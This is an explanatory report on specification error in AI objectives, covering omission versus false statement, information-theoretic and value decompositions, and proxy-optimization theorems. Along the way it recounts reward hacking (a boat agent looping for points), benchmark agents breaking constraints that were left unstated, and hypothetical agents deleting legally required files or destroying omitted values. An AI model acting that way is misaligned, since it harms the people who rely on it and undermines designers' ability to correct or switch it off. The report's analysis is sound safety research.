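# Specification error in AI objectives: what to write, what to leave out, and when to stop

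## What does a designer decide when writing an objective for an AI?

An AI system that chooses between actions needs a standard for telling better actions from worse ones. Machine-learning researchers call that standard the system's objective, and its designers have to supply it. They may write a scoring formula in code, collect judgements from human raters, or describe what they want in ordinary prose. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the word specification for conveying to a machine what its designers want it to do. Specification is fairly easy for some tasks, such as identifying which tiles of a picture contain a traffic light. It is harder for a robot that has to carry a mug across a room, because the designer also wants the mug to stay whole, the trip to be reasonably quick, and the many other objects in the room to remain unbroken.

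In practice, a designer decides how much to write, in what form, and when to stop. No designer has ever written down what they would want, on complete reflection, in every situation the AI could meet. The objective they write will probably leave something out or state something false, and the AI will act on it anyway.

### Designer, agent and environment

Theorists of specification error mostly work with a designer, an agent and an environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from a designer who has preferences about how the world goes, builds an agent, and decides whether to deploy it. At each moment the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on that action.

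A reward function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states the designer likes better. Chess is the clearest example. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to every other. The function needs no bonus for keeping the queen, because a good enough agent will work out that keeping it helps to win. The designer can therefore write the whole objective in one line, which is very unusual.

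Marklund and colleagues score a whole run of events, rather than a single state, by adding up the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less. This total, which they call the return, is Σ γ^t · r(s_{t+1}), where r is the reward function, s_{t+1} is the state reached after step t, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, from everything that has happened so far. One policy can lead to many different runs because the environment is partly random. The policy's expected value is the average of the returns of those runs, weighted by their probabilities.

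The true objective, r*, is the reward function that expresses what the designer really wants. The agent never receives it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three authors, represents what happens instead as a chain, r* → M → r̂. M is the designer's message, or specification, and r̂ (read "r-hat") is the proxy objective, which the agent ends up pursuing. The chain assumes that r̂ depends on r* only through M. A language model learns a great deal about human wants from its training text before any designer writes a specification, so for such a model the assumption is plausible only if M includes the training text.

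Rudner and Toner divide the same material slightly differently. Their ideal specification is the hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, their design specification is what the designer actually builds in, and their revealed specification is the behaviour people see after deployment. They call the design specification a proxy. It is still useful to distinguish the designer's text from the agent's eventual objective, because most modern systems acquire their objective through a learning process, which can go wrong even when the text is decent.

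### Code, preference data, documents and prompts

M can take very different forms. Marklund and colleagues' paper on consequentialist objectives describes a coding agent that maintains a company's software. The agent's rewards might come from a count of unit tests passed, data labelled by human annotators, a written constitution, or a mixture of all three.

Reward code is the oldest form of objective and the easiest to inspect. In one well-known case, researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as the reward. As Rudner and Toner recount, the agent learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. The specification and the proxy hardly differed here, since the agent maximised the points the designers had supplied, but the designers had wanted a boat that raced.

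A designer using preference data collects people's choices instead of writing a formula. People compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. These choices are the specification, and a learning algorithm uses them to infer a reward function, which is the proxy. In the usual method, which Van Roy describes, the model scores each clip by summing the rewards along it. It then models the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other as a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their scores, with even odds when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

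That extra step caused a failure in a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which Van Roy retells. They collected human choices between clips of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People had preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, but the fitting procedure had no way to record that their choices were about where the player was heading, so it treated the top of the ladder as valuable in itself. This could happen even if no rater made a mistake.

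A written document affects training only through the model that interprets it. In Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, people write down the principles behind their choices, and an AI model provides the training feedback by judging how closely behaviour follows them. The principles might ask for conduct that is helpful, harmless and honest, but a model has to interpret "harmless" in a particular case before it can score anything. Two companies could adopt the same document, use different models as judges, and end up with agents that pursue different objectives.

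The prompt that someone types before an agent starts work is also a specification. It's the only one most people will ever write, and they tend to write it quickly. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on task descriptions with missing or ambiguous constraints. The agents finished the task only 2.1 percentage points less often than with the full description, so someone who checked only for completion would have noticed almost no change. But the agents' compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

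### What the designer doesn't know

A designer may lack facts about the environment, such as how it will respond to an action or what state it is in now. Marklund and colleagues call this empirical uncertainty, and designers can reduce it by observing the environment.

Specification uncertainty is less familiar than uncertainty about facts, and it remains even when no facts are missing. Suppose a designer could, given enough time, write out exactly what they want in a programming language such as Python. Until they've done that work, they don't know which of the countless programs they might write is the right one. Someone who has to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head is in a similar position, because they have all the information they need but don't yet know the answer. Looking at the world more closely wouldn't help in either case, because what's missing is time and effort.

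The designer can have both kinds of doubt about the environment but, on this account, only specification uncertainty about r*, because Marklund and colleagues assume that people could in principle specify their own preferences if they had long enough. That is a big assumption, since some people, asked what they want in a situation they have never thought about, may have no answer, or may reach different answers depending on where they start. But the assumption provides a fixed target. Without some fact about what the designer would want, it makes no sense to say how far a specification fell short of it.

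Both kinds of doubt are represented by a probability distribution, called the prior, over how the environment works, what state it starts in, and what r* is. Much earlier work treats the prior as the agent's own beliefs, which the designer installs. Marklund and colleagues treat it as the designer's beliefs (they also allow for a third party's), and their reason seems right. Beliefs that the designer installs are part of the agent, so it makes little sense to evaluate the agent by them. For example, if an agent is built with the firm belief that nobody ever needs old files, deleting them all is excellent work according to that belief. Somebody has to judge the agent from outside, and the designer is the natural choice because the designer must decide whether to switch it on. A designer with foolish beliefs will still evaluate the agent badly.

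Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average taken before the designer starts thinking about what they want. The average covers everything the designer might turn out to want and the different agents they would build as they worked it out. It therefore measures a way of designing agents rather than any single finished agent.

### The designer's problem

A designer writing an objective for an AI has to decide which imperfect specification to use, because a perfect one is impractical to write. Economists face a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible state of the world, but usually nobody can write one, so economists study which incomplete contract is best. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this idea to AI, where a designer may have to choose between specifying a fuller reward structure now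 and putting off some decisions until they have learned more. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same view for language models, whose objectives stay underspecified because complete contracts are infeasible in practice.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for a similar choice in human communication. In its example, an expert teaching a novice to forage for mushrooms picks the utterance that leads to the highest expected reward from the novice's choices. The value of an utterance is U = U_present + (H − 1) · U_future, where U_present is the reward from the patch of mushrooms in front of them, U_future is the average reward over patches the novice might meet later, and H is the total number of patches. In the simulations, the expert could give either an instruction, which named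 one of nine mushrooms to pick, or a description, which gave a value to one feature such as being blue or spotted. When H was small, the expert often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions. When H was above two, an expert who could use descriptions used only descriptions.

These simulations involved no human teachers, but they show that a specification's quality depends on how many situations the agent will face that the designer can't see yet. The formula doesn't reward accuracy for its own sake, so an exaggeration can score higher than an accurate description when there is only one patch.

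*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), an earlier paper by four of the same five researchers, compares speakers by what they try to influence. One kind of speaker decides on the best action and tries to get the listener to take it. Another informs the listener's beliefs, leaves the decision to the listener, and judges the message by the expected value of whatever the listener then does. A designer who gives an AI an objective is mostly like the second speaker, because the point of having a capable agent is for it to act in situations where the designer hasn't picked the action.

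The mushroom expert has two luxuries that designers lack. The expert knows the true rewards, and talking is free. To drop the first, the designer has to average over their own prior about r* instead of plugging in a known value. To drop the second, they have to charge for writing. There's a precedent for the charge in *From partners to populations* (2021), a study of how conversation partners settle on shared terms, where the speaker's utility is how informative an utterance is minus its cost, and longer utterances cost more. Put together, these pieces give the designer's problem. Choose the specification m that maximises

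E[true value of the agent's behaviour given m] − cost of writing m

"True value" means value according to r*. The expectation E is the designer's, taken over what r* might be, how the environment might behave, and how the agent might read m. The cost includes hours of work and, as Van Roy points out, the burden of thinking. It must be in the same units as the value so that it can be subtracted. Often m is better understood as a plan for writing than as a finished text. For example, a designer can decide to spend the afternoon listing the folders that must be kept without yet knowing which ones the list will include.

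### An agent told to free disk space

In an invented example, a designer tells an agent to free disk space. The agent can delete every file over a year old, delete only duplicate files, or do nothing. The designer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the old files are worthless and a 0.2 probability that the law requires the company to keep them. The values below are in whatever unit the designer uses for everything else, including their own time.

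| What the agent does | Old files worthless (probability 0.8) | Old files legally needed (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every file over a year old | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Delete duplicates only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of each action is the sum of its two payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Deleting everything old is the best action in the more likely case, but its expected value is lower than that of not running the agent at all. Deleting duplicates is not the best action if the old files are worthless, but it does no harm in either case.

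The designer chooses the words of the objective, and so chooses only indirectly among the possible actions in the table. "Free up some disk space" is compatible with both the first and second rows, so what the agent does depends on how it reads the instruction. The three-word instruction "Delete duplicates only" points to the second row.

The 0.2 could represent either kind of uncertainty. If the designer doesn't know what the law says, it is empirical uncertainty. If the designer has the retention rules and the list of files but hasn't checked the files against the rules, no fact is missing, and the 0.2 is specification uncertainty, which an hour or two of tedious work would remove.

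## How does leaving something out differ from stating something false?

A designer who types "Free up some disk space" hasn't told the agent anything untrue, but has left out the law on keeping records. If they add "the old files are all worthless", they make a definite claim about what they want, and they themselves put the probability that it's wrong at 0.2. Either instruction could lose the same files, but the designer needs to add the law to the first and remove the claim from the second.

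Underspecification means leaving out information about the true objective that would have improved the agent's choice. Misspecification means conveying something false about that objective, so that the agent is confident of something untrue. An agent that has no permission to delete files can't break the retention rules, so a designer who leaves those rules out hasn't underspecified its task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, and that incompleteness alone doesn't make a specification unsafe. A false sentence that the agent disbelieves isn't misspecification, because it doesn't make the agent confident of anything untrue.

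Most research on AI objectives uses "misspecification" for both omissions and false statements. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applies it to any gap between what the designer intended and what they built. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls misspecification inevitable because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit, which is an argument about omission. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) uses the word for a reward function that doesn't fully capture what the user wants, and concentrates on subgoals the user never specified. No published work on AI objectives seems to define the two errors side by side. This account therefore combines Marklund and colleagues' model of a designer's message with ideas from information theory, decision analysis and statistics.

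### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory offers one way to measure the errors separately. The designer sends a message m about the true objective, r*. P(r*|m) is the belief about r* that a perfect reader would reach from m, starting from the designer's prior and knowing how the designer tends to write. Q(r*|m) is the belief the agent actually reaches. If r* is then revealed, the agent's penalty is −log₂ Q(r*|m), which is 0 if it was certain of the truth, 1 bit if it gave the truth a probability of 1/2, and infinite if it had ruled the truth out.

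To get the average penalty for one message, weight each possible objective r by its correct probability:

Σ P(r|m) · [−log₂ Q(r|m)]

Adding and subtracting log₂ P(r|m) inside the brackets splits this into two sums:

Σ P(r|m) · [−log₂ P(r|m)] + Σ P(r|m) · log₂[P(r|m) / Q(r|m)]

Averaging over all the messages the designer might send then gives

E[−log₂ Q(r*|m)] = H(r*|m) + E[KL(P(r*|m) || Q(r*|m))]

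The conditional entropy H(r*|m) is the uncertainty about r* that remains after a perfect reading. No reader could avoid it, so it measures what the designer left out. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct one. It is zero when the two beliefs match and positive otherwise, so it measures what the agent wrongly believes.

In the disk-space example, suppose r* depends on whether the old files are worthless or the company must keep them. If the designer would type "Free up some disk space" in either case, the instruction doesn't show which is true. The correct probability that the files are worthless stays at 0.8, and H is 0.72 bits. An agent that assigns this probability has an average log loss of 0.72 bits. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the files are worthless has an average log loss of 1.34 bits, of which 0.62 come from its false confidence.

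This measure fails for an agent with no doubt. In Marklund and colleagues' paper on consequentialist objectives, the agent maximises one fixed proxy. Treated as a belief, a fixed proxy puts all its probability on a single reward function, so the average penalty is infinite if there is any chance of error. The paper's own measure is the mutual information between r* and r̂, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It doesn't distinguish omissions from false statements either. A proxy equal to −r* has as much mutual information with r* as a perfect copy would, yet an agent pursuing it would seek out whatever the designer likes least.

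### Which errors wear off with more data

Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, prove the counterpart of this split for prediction. Their agent sees a series of inputs and outputs and has to give a probability for each possible next output. P* is the forecast of someone who knows exactly how the environment works, P̂ is the forecast that follows by Bayes' rule from the data so far, and P is whatever the agent forecasts. Given the data so far, the expected error is

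E[KL(P*||P)] = E[KL(P*||P̂)] + E[KL(P̂||P)]

KL(P*||P̂) measures the loss from not knowing enough yet, and KL(P̂||P) measures the loss from handling the data badly. An agent avoids the second loss completely by forecasting P̂.

Jeon and colleagues also show that if an agent knows only an incomplete description of the environment and uses it correctly, its expected error equals the information about the environment that it would still gain from seeing the next output. After that, they study only agents that forecast P̂, so their later results concern missing information, not false belief.

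Some false beliefs have less effect as data comes in. In a standard estimation problem, an agent estimates an unknown number from noisy readings, where the prior and each reading have a variance of 1. After n readings, Bayes' rule gives the prior mean a weight of 1/(n + 1) and splits the rest among the readings. If the prior mean is wrong by 3, the estimate differs from what it would have been with the correct prior mean by 0.3 after 9 readings and by 0.03 after 99.

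A missing feature is harder to repair than a false statement. Suppose the output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, and the agent never sees x₂. It can learn θ₁ perfectly and still miss θ₂x₂ in every prediction. If x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the agent's average squared error will stay θ₂² above the noise variance, however many examples it gets, until x₂ is added to its data.

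If a designer gives an agent a wrong guess about how much they value speed, feedback can correct it as long as the agent keeps learning and hasn't ruled out the correct answer. But if a reward model can't represent legal status, more comparisons won't teach it to take legal status into account. An agent with a fixed proxy won't correct either error, because it has stopped learning what the designer wants.

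Gaps that the agent can represent are much easier to fill, particularly if it knows where they are. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot starts with a diagnosis of which features the person left underspecified. It builds that diagnosis into its prior and tells the person which features its questions are about. In simulation and in a user study, the prior helped it recover the true reward faster than standard preference learning did. But the robot takes the diagnosis as given, so a mistake in it carries over into the prior, and the robot may never ask about the feature that matters.

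### Counting the loss in value

Bits measure how wrong the agent is about r*, and designers mostly care about what it does. The total loss in value also splits in two:

V_full − V_agent = (V_full − V_m) + (V_m − V_agent)

V_full is the expected value achieved by an agent that knows r*. V_m is the expected value of the best policy for an agent that knows only m and draws the right conclusions from it. V_agent is the expected value the actual agent achieves. All three are averages under the designer's prior, and neither bracket can be negative.

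V_full resembles what Marklund and colleagues call best-case value, but their best case also assumes complete knowledge of the environment. For specification error, we should compare the real agent with one that knows r* but knows no more about the environment. Otherwise we would blame the designer's text for things like a disk that was about to fail anyway.

With the disk-space payoffs, an agent that knew r* would delete everything old when the files were worthless and only duplicates when they weren't, so V_full is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The best use of "Free up some disk space" is to delete duplicates only, so V_m is 4. An agent that reads the designer's silence as near-certainty that the old files are worthless deletes them all, so V_agent is −2. It loses 10.8 in total, of which 4.8 comes from what the designer left out and 6 from the agent's false confidence. (Decision analysts call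 the 4.8 the expected value of perfect information.)

In this example, the omission alone still leaves the designer better off than not running the agent. Marklund and colleagues call the value of not deploying an agent the baseline value, which is 0 here, and call any performance below it detrimental. A careful agent stays above the baseline despite the gap in its instructions, while the overconfident agent falls below it.

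A designer who tests both agents only once will probably deploy the wrong one. The old files are worthless four times in five, and in those cases the overconfident agent scores 10 while the careful one scores 4. In the other fifth of cases, the overconfident agent scores −50.

The ranking of errors can also be very different when they are measured in bits rather than in value. The agents in this table receive the same message and differ only in the probability they assign to the old files being worthless, which should be 0.8.

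| Agent's belief that old files are worthless | Bits lost to false belief | What the agent does | Value lost to false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | Deletes duplicates | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | Deletes duplicates | 0 |
| 0.91 | 0.08 | Deletes everything old | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | Deletes everything old | 6 |

An agent with belief q expects 10q − 50(1 − q) from deleting everything old. It can get 4 from deleting duplicates, so deleting everything old is the better choice only when q is above 0.9. An agent at 0.10 is badly wrong about the designer's wishes, but the error does no harm because deleting duplicates is still its best choice. An agent at 0.91 has a belief about 24 times closer to the truth in bits, but it deletes everything old and does 6 units worse.

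The number of bits omitted likewise doesn't determine how much harm an omission does. If the designer had eight equally likely favourite colours for the progress bar, leaving out the colour would omit 3 bits, far more than the 0.72 bits about legal status, but would do almost no harm. *Underspecification* as defined above depends on value, since a detail counts only if it would have improved the agent's choice.

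*LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks given to AI agents, uses a similar distinction. It scores each removable piece of a task on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A piece that is easy to guess carries little information, even if it is critical. The pieces to worry about leaving out are those that are both critical and hard to guess.

### When silence becomes a statement

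Reward code assigns a number to every state, so a designer who leaves out legal records has in effect given them a weight of zero, which amounts to claiming not to care about them. An agent that took the code literally would delete every record in the archive to free one more megabyte. The designer only forgot the records, but the agent would act as if the false claim that they don't matter were certain.

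A prompt can leave a question open, because a capable reader knows that people leave things out, but the agent may not treat it as open. In *AM-Bench*'s experiments, a missing or ambiguous goal reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. In most of those runs the agent stayed within the constraints, and in some it paused to ask for the information it needed. Missing or ambiguous context didn't improve success but used an average of 66,600 more tokens (units of text a model processes), plausibly because agents were searching for the right data source. When constraints were missing or ambiguous, agents mostly finished the job but often broke the constraints.

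This difference probably arises because an agent can't continue without a goal, so it has to notice when one is missing, whereas a missing constraint makes the job easier. Agents also succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, perhaps because an agent can infer from even a vague constraint that one exists. Agents behaved much as if they took a missing constraint for permission, but *AM-Bench* measured behaviour and not belief, so some may have suspected a constraint and gone ahead anyway.

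Agents that learn from people's choices can make the same mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shop that stocks two packets of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she preferred the expensive one, though she never rejected the cheap one. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

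*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from this kind of misreading with differences in how informative people's behaviour is. In the experiments, a robot inferred people's rewards from behaviour that was irrational in various ways. When the robot knew how a person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made their reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. The robot did much worse when it applied one default model to everyone, assuming that people usually choose well but slip at random. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see the better one further away, and the robot concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. The damage from using the wrong model was much larger than the variation between kinds of irrationality. That doesn't show that misreading does more harm than missing information in general, because the comparison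 is only with that variation, not with everything the behaviour failed to reveal.

### Does the boundary hold?

If an agent's reading can turn a gap into a falsehood, the two errors may not look very different. A small calculation makes the problem sharper. Suppose the designer always sends a certain message when the old files are worthless, and also sends it with probability ε when the company must keep them. The message could be silence, with ε as the chance that the designer forgets to mention a legal duty. It could equally be the sentence "the old files are worthless", with ε as the chance that the designer writes it by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the files are needed as

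0.2ε / (0.8 + 0.2ε)

Deleting everything is the best response to the message if this probability is below 0.1, which requires ε to be below 4/9 (about 0.44). An agent is therefore right to read silence as indifference if its designer remembers to mention legal duties more than 5/9 of the time. But even an agent told outright that the files are worthless should delete only the duplicates if its designer is careless enough about such statements.

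Nobody can sort errors into the two kinds from the designer's text alone, because the kind of error also depends on how the reader interprets the text. A perfect reader treats a false sentence from an unreliable writer as weak evidence, and any loss that remains counts as missing information. Van Roy begins his lecture notes with King Midas, who asks a genie to turn everything he touches into gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter. One could say that the king left out the exceptions, or that the word "everything" was false. Van Roy suggests that a genie aware of its own uncertainty could have asked whether the king really meant food as well. The wish is incomplete for that genie, but false for one that takes it literally.

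The designer can also be at fault for a misreading. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards to users who have wrong beliefs about the agent, or who can't work out how it will act on a given reward. A designer who writes for a sensible colleague but gives the text to a literal-minded optimiser has misjudged the reader. The 6 units of loss in the disk-space example come from a mismatch between writer and reader, and changing either could remove the mismatch.

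The size of each error also depends on whose prior we use. Someone who put the chance of a legal duty at 0.05 would calculate that deleting everything was worth 7 on average, compared with 4 for deleting duplicates. That person would therefore conclude that the overconfident agent made the best use of its instructions.

The distinction between leaving something out and stating something false depends on the prior, how the objective is written and read, and which actions are available. It is less tidy than the dictionary distinction, but still useful because the two losses have different remedies. If the designer can get the agent to treat whatever the objective omits as unknown, they recover 6 units without telling it anything more about the files. To recover the other 4.8, somebody has to find out whether the company needs the files.

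### Other meanings of the words

Researchers who test agents use "underspecification" in much the same sense as this report, for information missing from a task. *LHAW* distinguishes missing goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on which kinds of missing information made agents fail or diverge on 33 tasks.

In machine learning more broadly, "underspecified" often has a different meaning, which comes from a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in deployment. The models might differ only in the random seed used to start training. This definition concerns the pipeline and its tests, and need not involve what the designer wants. But the two meanings can overlap. If the training data are part of the designer's message, and they leave open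 what the model should do in some situation, each trained model will still do something there. The seed, rather than the designer, then determines what the model does, and the model may act with complete confidence.

The closest parallel to the split between leaving something out and stating something false is in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Researchers there study two problems separately. Partial identifiability occurs when the behaviour fits several reward functions and so doesn't determine which is right. Misspecification occurs when the learner has a wrong model of how the person's behaviour depends on their reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses how wrong that model can be before the inference fails, and builds on earlier work about partial identifiability. The parallel is imperfect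 because "misspecification" here refers to the learner's model of the person, not to anything the person said.

Statisticians tend to treat omissions as a kind of misspecification. AnalystNotes, a set of study notes for finance exams, lists omitted variables among the ways to misspecify a regression. This makes sense because leaving something out can produce a false estimate. Suppose y equals β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, and an analyst leaves out x₂. With plenty of data, the estimated effect of x₁ is close to β₁ + β₂δ, where δ is the slope from regressing x₂ on x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, δ is zero and the estimate is still right on average. If they are related, the estimate wrongly includes some of x₂'s effect. *Specification Error*, a reference article on the statistical term, notes that only some forms of misspecification give misleading estimates.

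A reward model can go wrong in the same way. For example, a designer may always keep the files that the law requires, most of which happen to be PDFs. A reward model trained on these choices, with no variable for legal status, will reward keeping PDFs instead. A system that uses this model will then keep an old holiday brochure because it is a PDF and delete a spreadsheet that the tax office requires.

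*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses a reward with this kind of false content as r = αq + (1 − α)s. Here q is the output's actual acceptability, s is a spurious feature that people's recorded choices happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. If α is above zero, a spurious feature that is the same for every output leaves the ranking correct, so it does harm only when it varies, as it does between a brochure and a spreadsheet.

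A partial description doesn't have to produce false beliefs. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, studies experiments in which one person's treatment affects other people. In a vaccine trial, an analyst might describe each person's situation only by what happened in their own household. That description can define the effect the analyst wants to study, and it can also imply that nothing outside the household matters. Sävje uses it only for the first purpose. He defines specification error as the difference between a person's actual outcome and the outcome expected from the partial description. He proves that estimates of average effects still converge on the right answer if these errors are only weakly related across people, even if individual errors are large. A designer usually can't count on errors cancelling out, because a thousand copies of an agent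 with the same reward function will all be wrong about the same files.

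## What does each error cost once an agent optimises the specification?

The overconfident disk-space agent could do only limited damage because it had just three actions to choose from. A more capable agent has many more, and it searches them for whatever scores highest on its proxy objective. If the proxy overrates some bad state, a better search is more likely to find it. The harm from an error therefore depends on how well the agent optimises, and it grows differently for omissions than for false statements.

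### A proxy that covers only part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses omission. The designer cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists the level of each. True value, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of them. The proxy gives the agent the correct direction for those J attributes and no information about the others.

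Resources are limited, so the agent can't keep raising every attribute. A cost function C(s) rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The agent moves the world from one possible state to another, improving the proxy for as long as it can.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so the true value U is the sum of their levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is the easiest of the four to measure and community well-being the hardest. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true value of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it could pass through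 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the true value peaks at 20. It then continues to about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the true value is 14.14. Someone who saw only the rise to 20 would have thought the proxy was excellent. In the simulations, the true value eventually fell whichever two attributes the proxy covered.

If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the agent could lower it, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy, and score higher. So if the agent settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is as low as it can go.

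### How low can the true value go?

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical critique of the model, uses a smaller case to show how large the loss can be. The case has two attributes, ad revenue (x) and well-being (y). True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Within that limit, the highest possible true value is 6.64, reached when x and y are both 3.32.

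| Stage | Revenue x (the proxy) | Well-being y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent has used the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Agent has traded away some well-being | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| End, if the floor for y is 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| End, if the floor is −5 | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |
| End, if the floor is −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Between the last two rows, the agent gives up 95 units of well-being for about 0.002 units of revenue, because losing well-being does not lower the proxy score.

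Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the final true value can be arbitrarily low under two conditions. First, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Second, the minimum value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. They also show that whenever compactness fails, the result fails for some proxy.

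The proof starts with a level of true value, say 0. Compactness guarantees that one of the possible states worth at least 0 has the highest revenue, and here that state is x = 4.318, y = −4.318. If y can go lower, the agent can take a little from it and put the freed resources into x. The new state has more revenue than every state worth at least 0, so it must be worth less than 0. An agent that maximises revenue will end up with at least this much revenue, so its final state must also be worth less than 0. The same argument works for −100 or any other level, provided y can go low enough.

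Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), which is roughly the true value gained per unit of resources used on it. Compactness holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, raising an attribute always takes at least some fixed amount of resources per unit, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and approaches zero.

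Neth has two good objections. First, the theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and they may not be. With a floor of 0 and a start at x = 2 and y = 2, the agent raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, so the designer gains from a badly incomplete proxy. Second, compactness excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value, which is strange because an agent can do plenty of harm even when there's a limit to how bad things can get.

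He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must start above its floor, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor must be worse than the starting state. Because the agent drives omitted attributes to their floors, it then must end in a worse state than it started in. The condition holds for a start at 3 and 3, because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails for a start at 2 and 2. It's also easier to think about than compactness, because a designer can ask whether a world with no well-being would be worse than today's, however much revenue it had.

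These results are all about where the agent ends up, and they give no idea of how long it takes to get there.

### Limiting impact or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it covers when the others are at those levels, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the two-attribute case, well-being stays at 3, revenue rises to 3.58, and the designer gets 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. But the agent has to avoid changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to implement robustly.

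The second remedy is to let the designer check the world regularly and either replace the proxy or switch the agent off. These checks guarantee nothing on their own, because the agent could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a little revenue before the first one. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. So the remedy also assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for raising the proxy.

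With an efficient agent, the designer should put the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy. At x = 2 and y = 4, for example, a small increase in revenue costs a quarter as much as the same increase in well-being, so revenue is four times as sensitive. Rewarding revenue alone then raises the true value from 6 towards 6.64. Once both levels reach 3.32, the sensitivities are equal and the designer has to stop the agent. The guarantee requires smooth functions with U concave and C convex, so that marginal returns don't rise and marginal costs don't fall. It also requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and not to obstruct the person changing its proxy.

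If the designer combines the two remedies and always rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, the agent approaches the best possible state. This result requires both sets of assumptions.

Neth notes that the designer probably left attributes out because they couldn't measure them. Updating the proxy in this way requires knowing how sensitive each of those attributes is, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a proxy. He prefers a less ambitious version, where the designer stops the agent when things seem to be getting worse overall. The designer then needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling. This version doesn't guarantee a gain, since true value could fall from the start. It also requires the agent to let people switch it off.

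### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a mistake that designers make very easily. Some states are worth reaching only because they lead somewhere better. A proxy that rewards the agent for being in such a state falsely conveys that the state is good in itself.

Their example has three states. The common state has a true reward of 0, the instrumental goal (the means) has −1, and the terminal goal (the end) has M, which is large. The agent can move or stay. Each time it tries to move from the common state, it reaches the means with probability ε. Moving from the means takes it to the end, after which it returns to the common state. It can stay at the means indefinitely, but not at the end.

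The designer wants the highest average reward per step. Always moving achieves it, with an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). Staying at the means forever gives the worst possible average, −1.

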